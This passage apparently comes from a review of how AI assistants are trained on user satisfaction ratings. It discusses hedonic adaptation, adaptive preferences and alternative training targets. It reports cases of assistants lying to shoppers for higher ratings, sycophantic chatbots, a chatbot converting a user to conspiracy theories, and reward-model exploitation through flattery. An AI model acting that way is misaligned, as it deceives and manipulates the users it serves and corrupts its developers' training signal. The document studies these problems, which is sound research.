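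On this account, the woman with the tax questions has mostly stopped thinking about her taxes, though she may also spend fewer evenings worrying over forms. Kahneman's team found that American women's strongest negative feeling outweighed their strongest positive one about 18% of the time, and Kahneman estimates that removing all commuting would cut this to about 16.5%. People don't rate the unpleasant time they avoid, such as a commute they didn't have to make, so even a hedonist can agree that ratings miss some of the good an assistant does.

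Kahneman later gave up the idea that felt happiness is all that matters. He and Riis withdrew his earlier claim that life satisfaction is just a flawed indicator of felt happiness, partly because people care deeply about the story of their lives. In the lecture he calls his old position "not tenable" and replaces it with a hybrid, in which both how a life feels and how the person judges it count. The two correlate at only about 0.4, or perhaps 0.6 after correcting for measurement error, and he sees no obvious way to trade one off against the other. Kahneman and Riis don't say what well-being is when the two measures diverge. A hedonist could accept this evidence and still reject the hybrid view, because people can care about things that do them no good.

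### If welfare is getting what one wants

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, object that a government that judged welfare by mood alone might conclude that a rise in paraplegia made nobody much worse off. They asked colostomy patients how much of a hypothetical ten years of remaining life they would give up to live the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%, although the patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. In a 1976 study that the paper cites, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

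These patients knew the illness from experience, but healthy people may misjudge a condition they have never had. Loewenstein and Ubel therefore describe an exercise in which people thought about how their feelings after past events had changed over time. Afterwards, they rated quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher. But in a second experiment, the exercise had no significant effect on how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. They had apparently accepted that they would adapt to the disability, but still wanted to avoid it.

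Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people want things besides good moods, such as a wide range of options, including ones they never use. In another study they recount, three-quarters of respondents would shorten a healthy life to get better care in its final month, typically giving up more than seven months. They also suggest that a wine connoisseur enjoys an ordinary glass less than a novice does but wouldn't want to lose her palate. She is glad to have raised her own reference point, even though she lost some pleasure by doing so.

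*Utility and Happiness* (Kimball and Willis, 2023) offers an economic theory of why feelings could fade while welfare in this sense stays high. It defines utility by what people choose and proposes that happiness has two parts. One is a lasting baseline mood, which people value alongside other things, much as they value health. The other is elation, a short-lived response to news about how well one's whole life will go. When the woman first got the better assistant, she was pleased to learn that her life had improved. Four months later, her elation has faded because the improvement is no longer news, though her life is still better. This theory is close to the idea that satisfaction is a prediction error, but Kimball and Willis do not take the error to be what matters.

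They apply the same reasoning to the Easterlin paradox. Americans' reported happiness has hardly risen, but few would choose the life of a random person fifty years ago over that of a random person today. Millions of migrants make a similar choice when they leave close communities for rich countries where they start at the bottom. If such choices are the right test of welfare, satisfaction surveys measure it poorly, as Adler (2013) also argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*.

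Choices can also mislead. Asking a patient to trade years of life for normal bowels makes him think about his colostomy, and people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, so the 18 months may be too high. The adaptation exercise doesn't remove this worry, because people who did it were still thinking about the disability when they made their trades.

Choices also depend on the reference point. According to Kahneman, former colostomy patients would give up about twice as much as current patients to avoid the condition. He concludes from such results that there may be no stable preference to measure, and compares the search for one to physicists' attempts to measure the ether.

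Loewenstein and Ubel also see problems with relying on people's choices as they stand. They describe people choosing between two operations for colon cancer, one with a 20% risk of death and the other with a 16% risk of death and a 4% risk of a complication such as a colostomy. Most people chose the first, even though more than 90% said they would rather have any of the complications than die. Loewenstein and Ubel therefore want people to learn what each outcome feels like to those who live with it before they choose, while remaining free to give other things more weight.

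Better information wouldn't help if the wants themselves had adapted. The man with the chatbot may know exactly what an evening with friends is like and no longer want one. Tan and colleagues think preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant, because they change with time and context.

### If contentment can hide deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes concludes they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his 1983 book, *Sour Grapes*, to discuss adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. If welfare is getting what one wants, giving the fox some grapes would make it better off, but so would moving them further away until it lost interest. Elster thought the fault in such a preference lay in how it forms. The fox didn't choose to want less, as a monk might, but changed its mind without noticing.

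Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum put more weight on what the person ends up accepting. In their account, as Elizabeth Barnes reconstructs it, a preference is adaptive if limited options produced it and it is a preference for something worse than the person could otherwise have had. A woman whose family never let her go to school may be content without being able to read. On the mental-state view, she has lost nothing unless reading would have made her happier. Sen and Nussbaum would ask what she is able to do and to be, which they call her capabilities, and would count her illiteracy as a deprivation however she feels about it. (Some writers want to judge AI by a similar standard, among them Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*.)

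This view best explains why a contented person can still have grounds for complaint. It also explains why contentment is most misleading among people who have been deprived the longest, since they have had the most time to adjust. But someone has to decide what counts as being worse off, and that person may be wrong.

Barnes, a philosopher, makes this point in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that being disabled is bad for people in some respects and good in others, and doesn't by itself make a life worse overall. Much of her evidence is testimony from disabled people, including some who say they value being disabled. Critics reply that this testimony reflects adaptive preferences.

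Jessica Begon's review *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018) sets out Barnes's answer. Barnes argues that Elster's test would disqualify far too many preferences, because few form in a fully rational way. Sen and Nussbaum's test works only if disability is worse than the alternative, which is the point in dispute. Limited options can't establish that disability is worse, since every body limits its owner. Men can't give birth, for example, yet nobody thinks a man who is happy with his life must be deceiving himself. Barnes adds that dismissing disabled people's testimony about their own lives can entrench prejudice against people whom others already tend to ignore.

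Begon thinks Barnes draws too general a conclusion. Barnes accepts that some disabilities may simply be bad, so her argument can't show, for any given disability, that removing it would bring no benefit. Begon also warns of the opposite danger, that people who don't recognise their mistreatment won't complain, and others will conclude that nothing is wrong. In a separate article, Begon argues that a preference can be a poor guide to what society owes someone without being irrational or a poor guide to her interests. For example, a wheelchair user who has stopped minding that she can't get into the town hall may be right that her life is going well and still be entitled to a ramp.

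Barnes's argument supports believing what people say about their lives, which includes much more than their moods. If a colostomy patient tells researchers that he is cheerful and that he would give up 18 months of life to be rid of the colostomy, taking him at his word means believing both. A missing thumbs up is hardly testimony. A developer who decides that the tax assistant still benefits the woman contradicts nothing she has said, and she might well agree if asked. Deciding that the man is worse off without his friends, when he says he is fine, is much closer to what Barnes warns against.

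### Human reward functions as a target

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, looks for a target that underlies both satisfaction and choice. He starts by testing any set of human values that an AI might learn, asking whether a life that scored highly by those values would be good for the person living it. To apply the test without choosing a theory of welfare, he uses a list of goods that philosophers often accept, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He is also wary of any target that would give high scores to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

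His candidate is the human reward function, meaning a person's innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what to value. It assigns positive values to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative values to injury and illness. People have to learn to value ice cream, books or a particular friend. In temporal-difference learning, this function gives the reward r, not the prediction error. If the function is innate, it doesn't change as a person gets used to her circumstances, so a target based on it would avoid much of the reference-point problem.

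Butlin finds some reason for optimism. A life with plenty of reward would include food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might seem to lack knowledge and achievement, but some psychologists and computer scientists think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities. (That part of the reward would fade as a skill became complete, much as satisfaction does.)

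He also gives three reasons for pessimism. First, the brain has to generate its own reward signals from what a person perceives, so stimulating the brain directly might produce a high-reward life with nothing good in it. Second, the relation between pleasure and reward is unclear, and if they are the same, a sufficiently pleasant simulation would provide very high reward. Third, people seem to learn values through several systems, which may not share one reward function. The framework may also be a poor model of human choice.

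Butlin's optimism about relationships depends on the assumption that people need real friends to get high levels of social reward. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot that remembered nothing between conversations. If feeling understood is enough to produce the reward, an AI that maximised that reward would have little reason to send the man with the chatbot back to his friends.

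### The two cases compared

| What welfare is | The woman's unnoticed improvement | The man's unfelt loss |
|---|---|---|
| How life feels | A benefit only if it makes other parts of her life more pleasant | A harm only if his life would feel better with friends |
| Getting what one wants | A benefit if she would still choose to keep it | A harm if he would still choose to have friends; otherwise disputed |
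| Having certain goods | A benefit if it gives her something on the list, such as more freedom | A harm, since nearly every list includes friendship |

All three theories can accept the same facts about how the two people feel. They disagree about the woman because hedonists deny that something can be good for her without affecting her experience, while the others say it can. If the man has stopped wanting friends, people who think welfare is getting what one wants must also decide which of his wants count. They could go by his present wants, the ones he had before the chatbot, or the ones he would have if he tried seeing his friends again for a month. Only the first option guarantees that he counts as no worse off.

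For a hedonist, adaptation is an obstacle only if people have become stricter in their ratings without feeling less pleasure. If the pleasure itself has faded, the lower rating is correct. Reference dependence is still an obstacle, because a brilliant answer today can make an ordinary one tomorrow less pleasant, and today's rating doesn't include that loss of pleasure. Hedonists also have to accept that an assistant could benefit a user just by lowering her standards, if she felt better as a result and lost no other pleasures.

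If welfare is getting what one wants, adaptation makes ratings misleading, but a developer can avoid much of this problem by asking people to choose. The woman, for example, can choose to keep an assistant even though it no longer excites her. Reference dependence is harder to avoid because it affects choices too, as the difference between current and former colostomy patients shows.

Both obstacles remain if welfare consists in having certain goods, and adaptation is the more serious. People who have adapted to a loss may not complain about it, so others can fail to notice it, and sometimes they no longer want the thing back. The developer can uncontroversially check whether the woman's tax returns are still correct, since she asked for correct returns. But checking whether the man still sees his friends requires the developer to decide that he ought to have friends, and the man may reasonably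 answer that this is none of the developer's business.

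## Alternatives to momentary satisfaction as a training target

Developers who distrust thumbs-up ratings could collect them later or more often, correct them for what the rater expected, or train on something else. Researchers have proposed all of these approaches and tested a few. The proposals that best address adaptation also leave the most room for someone other than the user to decide what is good for the user.

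### Asking later

Training on hindsight ratings, which people give once they know the consequences, made the shopping assistant far more honest. Liang and colleagues only simulated the consequences, but they argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to lie. The simulator has no access to the conversation, so its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the shopper. An assistant could still learn to recommend products that the simulator wrongly favours. Although the training covered only shopping, the models trained on hindsight ratings also did better than those trained on immediate feedback in general tests of truthfulness, invented facts, sycophancy and privacy.

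But a developer can wait too long. Suppose an honest assistant gives a user a benefit worth 1, while a boastful one gives her a benefit worth 0.5 and a false hope worth 1. The false hope halves every week as she learns the truth, and her pleasure in the real benefit fades by 10% a week. With these made-up numbers, she would give the following ratings:

| Weeks before the rating | 0 | 1 | 4 | 26 |
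|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Boastful assistant | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Users asked immediately rate the assistant that boasts more highly, and after half a year they rate the two assistants almost the same. Here the best time to ask is after about four weeks. In practice, it would depend on how fast hopes and pleasures fade, which varies by benefit.

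Late ratings also rely on memory, which gives too much weight to peaks and endings. A simulation avoids that problem but would have to predict adaptation, which people do badly. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel far worse than patients actually felt, and a language model that learned from human writing may make the same mistake.

Late signals are hard to learn from as well. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) points out that even when the developers of a recommender system can see whether users came back, they struggle to tell which earlier recommendations were responsible. This can happen within a single conversation. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs up came to favour long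 answers over clarifying questions.

### Adding up many reports

A developer could instead ask a sample of users how they feel at random moments over several months, and add up the answers. This avoids memory errors and, if it goes on long enough, includes the disappointment that follows a false promise. It doesn't solve the adaptation problem, because under the adaptation-level formula, total satisfaction depends only on where the reference point starts and ends.

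The same fact suggests a better way to use the reports. Each day's feeling moves the reference point by a fraction a of itself, so a developer who knew a could work out the objective level:

X_t = AL_0 + u_t + a·(u_0 + u_1 + … + u_(t−1))

In Frederick and Loewenstein's example week, Sunday's feeling is −0.25 and the six earlier feelings add up to 4.5. The starting reference point is 3 and *a* is 0.5, so the formula gives 3 − 0.25 + (0.5 × 4.5) = 5, which is correct.

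Small errors can ruin this correction. If a is really 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, a lasting benefit will eventually appear half as large as it is. Errors in the ratings also build up. If a is 0.2, a user who rates each day 0.1 points too high would seem to have gained about 2 points after 100 days. No one seems to have experimented with training an assistant on such totals, corrected or not.

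A simple total also gives every moment of a life the same weight. Tan and colleagues note that it is hard to know how to weigh a person's past, present and future selves against one another, and that a person may be more than a collection of moments.

### Modelling the rater

If raters' expectations distort their ratings, a developer could try to model those expectations. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) modeled one such expectation, the rater's belief about what the AI can do, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Suppose a rater compares two videos of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer, safer road. If she thinks the car drives perfectly, she will prefer the cliff road. A car that steers imperfectly may then learn from her choice to take the cliff road, and drive off the edge.

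In their model, the chance that she prefers the first video is

P = σ(α·(S₁ − S₂)), with S = Σ γᵗ A(s_t, a_t)

σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and α sets how reliably she chooses. A(s, a) is how much better action a is in situation s than what she believes the car would achieve on average from there. This is also the action's expected temporal-difference error, given her beliefs. In this model, she therefore prefers whichever driving is better relative to what she expected of the car.

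Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward can be lost because of a rater's wrong belief. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent's total reward falls short of the best that any set of choices could have produced by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without random error and that the agent obeys every choice. The limit is also loose. With γ at 0.99, an error of 1 point could reduce total reward by as much as 100 points.

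They also trained agents in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agents acted at random part of the time and simulated raters held different beliefs about how often. When the agents acted at random half the time, raters who knew this produced better agents than raters who assumed the agents would act perfectly, with an average score of −7.36 against −8.45. But with 10% random actions, the raters who assumed perfect behavior produced the better agents, with 3.11 against 1.47. Raters with accurate beliefs therefore don't always give the best training data.

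Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices by showing some participants a video of the car driving well, others a video of it crashing, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. Among the 138 people in the final analysis, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The researchers also counted only answers given with extremely high confidence.

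One recommendation is to show raters a representative sample of the AI's current behaviour before asking for judgements. This would give raters similar and more accurate reference points without anyone having to estimate the raters' beliefs. The sample has to be representative because a developer could lower raters' standards by showing only failures. Ratings from different rounds of training would still not be comparable, since the sample would improve along with the AI. The method also does not correct for adaptation, such as when a regular user no longer gets pleasure from correct tax answers.

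Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, took a different approach and gave less weight to choices that look biased. They start from the usual formula but set β separately for each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·(r_A − r_B))

β = σ(k·(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply the weight β drops around θ. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and has almost no effect on the reward model.

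Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 problems designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Simulated raters picked the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on their choices with the varying β gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% for models trained on the same choices with a fixed β. The method depends on how accurately the language model that judges the choices can spot a bias. The share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points where that accuracy was above 85%, but by at most 1 point where it was below 55%.

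Bias is easier to spot than adaptation in these problems because they have right answers. If a correct tax answer gets no thumbs up, a developer can't tell from the text alone whether the user is used to good answers or just busy. Lowering β gives the user's choice less weight but doesn't show what the answer was worth to her. Even if a developer could identify every adapted user and discount their choices, the reward model would learn mostly from newcomers, whose first reactions may exaggerate an improvement.

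### Asking about helpfulness

Some ratings seem to fade less than others. In the four-week trial of warm and cold models, ratings of helpfulness held steady, while the warm models lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them. A developer could therefore ask users whether an answer helped rather than whether they liked it.

Tan and colleagues point out that paid raters already make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. A rater can make these judgements without consulting her feelings, just as a driving examiner can pass a competent driver without enjoying the ride. A written standard would also help keep her judgements from drifting.

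Steadiness alone is a poor reason to choose a signal, though. If everyone always answered "4", the ratings would never fade, but they would be useless. Since people found the warm and cold models about equally helpful, the trial couldn't show whether a real difference in helpfulness would have lasted.

Even if a satisfaction signal registered real differences and never faded, it could still reflect false beliefs. For example, a shopper who gets a false answer about a television will call the answer helpful until the television arrives and they discover the error.

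### Measuring what happens to people

Developers could also train on outcomes instead of ratings. Task results best avoid both obstacles, because whether a tax return is correct doesn't depend on what the user expected or how used to correct returns she is. Health questionnaires are less reliable because people also answer them relative to some standard. A man who has got used to being alone may not report feeling lonely.

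Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They suggest using self-reports and observed outcomes to track users' mood and loneliness over long periods, along with whether they become more autonomous, skilled and resilient. Since such data are hard to collect, they also suggest quicker measures that might predict long-term flourishing. One is whether a person feels more autonomous, competent and connected to others. Another is whether the assistant helped her finish a task while teaching her enough to do it alone next time. Using this second measure could reward an assistant for making itself less necessary. They propose these measures as ideas for research and do not test them.

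Outcome measures need far more people than ratings do. In the four-week trial, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations in social health. A developer would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small, and would get only one comparison between two versions. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their shopping assistant on 10,000 comparisons.

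*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* addresses a similar problem by training on behaviour observable within a session that predicts whether users return. An AI company could likewise look for early signs that predict users' health. But a sign can predict good health without causing it, just as people who give hearts may stay with a chatbot because they were already enthusiastic.

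### What people would endorse on reflection

Some researchers propose training AI on what a person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. Tan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It corrects preferences that are based on mistakes, such as wanting a television because of a false claim about its resolution. But it doesn't help when a preference has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the new preference needn't be better informed than the old one.

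Tan and colleagues propose training general-purpose assistants to meet a standard of good assistance, which society would have to work out collectively. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it leaves hard choices to her. It recognises that her values can matter more than a momentary request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. A correct answer to a tax question would meet this standard even if it no longer pleased the user. They see existing methods that train models on written principles as steps in this direction.

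Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that appealing to informed preferences hides the difficult part, which is deciding what counts as full information. They want to specify what form a value can take, so that a system can tell values from impulses, addictions and slogans. In one version, a value is something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice, and not merely as a means to something else. Someone who asks for help with healthy living might turn out to care about enjoying physical activity more than about her test results.

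In one study, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. At first, some participants wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

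This could help with adaptation, because the woman with the tax questions may still value being free of money worries long after she has stopped feeling pleased about it. But the interview would show only what matters to her, and a developer would still have to measure outcomes to learn whether the assistant is providing it. The 89% figure is itself a satisfaction signal. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that approaches like theirs are still mostly theoretical.

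### Limits on changing the user

Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how far it changes her. One of these limits compares her preferences θ under the AI's policy π with what they would have been under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

The function d measures the distance between the expected preferences under the two policies, B is a budget for total influence, and δ_max is the limit per step. If θ includes the reference point, the rule would stop an assistant from pushing a user's standards far below where they would otherwise be.

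It would also penalise an assistant for getting better. Suppose quality rises from 3 to 5 and the user's reference point, which would have stayed at 3 under the baseline, adapts at a rate of 0.5. The distance between the actual and baseline reference points is 1 after a day, then 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The total passes a budget of 10 after six days. It keeps growing even though the user's standard has almost stopped moving, so any lasting influence will eventually exceed any fixed budget.

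Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each step to slow change, but as written it caps how far she is from the baseline, not how fast she moves away from it. Capping the increase in Δ from one step to the next would come closer to what they describe.

They also propose that a person's factual errors must not grow on average, which would rule out false claims about televisions. Another constraint is that, when she looks back at the end, she must not strongly prefer any readily available alternative to what happened. This second constraint wouldn't have protected Bob, who approved of conspiracy theories once the AI had converted him, so it needs to be combined with the limit on influence.

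Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave developers to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of each limit. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor instead of with no help. They also concede that a baseline of doing nothing works badly for people already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Developers also can't observe θ directly, so they would have to infer it from what people say and do, with all the problems that ratings have.

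### The paternalism objection

Most of these proposals allow a developer to overrule what a user says she likes. Many people would object that how she lives is her own business, and that companies may mistake their own values for her good. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system designed to promote flourishing could contain hidden assumptions about how to live, push users towards a narrow set of values, and present this as kindness.

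Horter and colleagues themselves raise the objection that their method lets a language model decide which human choices to discount. They reply that it discounts choices only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for mistakes about probability, which people can recognise once someone explains them. It doesn't extend to adaptation, because a user who has stopped feeling pleased hasn't made a mistake.

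Laukkonen and colleagues rely on consent, and think users could choose either a system that holds them to their long-term goals or one that just follows instructions. This would suit Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later requests for junk food. But if she later says she has changed her mind about her diet, the developer still has to decide which request the assistant should honour. And the man with the chatbot may never ask for guidance, because he doesn't feel that anything is missing.

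Edelman and colleagues argue that they restrict only the form of people's values, much as grammar restricts the form of sentences but not what people can say. But their restrictions aren't entirely neutral. For example, they would exclude acquiring wealth as only a means to other things, which some people would dispute.

Training on plain ratings also involves value judgements. It treats whatever the user feels when she rates a response as authoritative, even if the assistant has shaped that feeling. Edelman and colleagues object that preference-based methods treat manipulated choices as valid expressions of what people want. Their objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks ratings are neutral, but it doesn't entitle developers to replace the user's judgement with their own.

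A less intrusive option is to give the user the evidence and let him decide. An assistant could tell the man that he used to mention his friends every week and now rarely does, and ask whether he is happy with that. If he said yes, the assistant would drop the subject.

### When plain ratings may be good enough

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) criticises plain ratings but accepts that developers can collect judgements of single sessions cheaply and train on them easily. Ratings also record the user's own verdict, and the developer doesn't need a theory of what makes the user's life go well.

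Tan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences can work in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. People usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, there. A badly learned reward also does limited damage if the system has only a narrow job. Kanwal and Tran think that safeguards should grow with a system's influence, and that simpler methods may be enough when its influence is small and brief. When users compare two answers side by side, differences in their expectations are also unlikely to change which one they choose.

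Ratings can mislead even when a task is short and narrow, as the shopping experiments showed. The simulated shoppers could not check the assistant's claims before rating it. Someone who asks for code can run it before giving a rating, which will then reflect whether the code works.

Even informative ratings can be a poor direct training target. In a small study described in *CharacterFlywheel*, models that predicted users' reactions ranked versions of the chatbot much as the main reward model did. But when the developers considered training the chatbot directly on these predictions, they found several ways the chatbot could exploit them. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied a user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer. And because the balance of positive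 and negative ratings varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, a model could predict a rating from the activity alone. After a failed experiment with the twelfth version, the developers used the predictions only as extra scores when choosing the best of several candidate answers.
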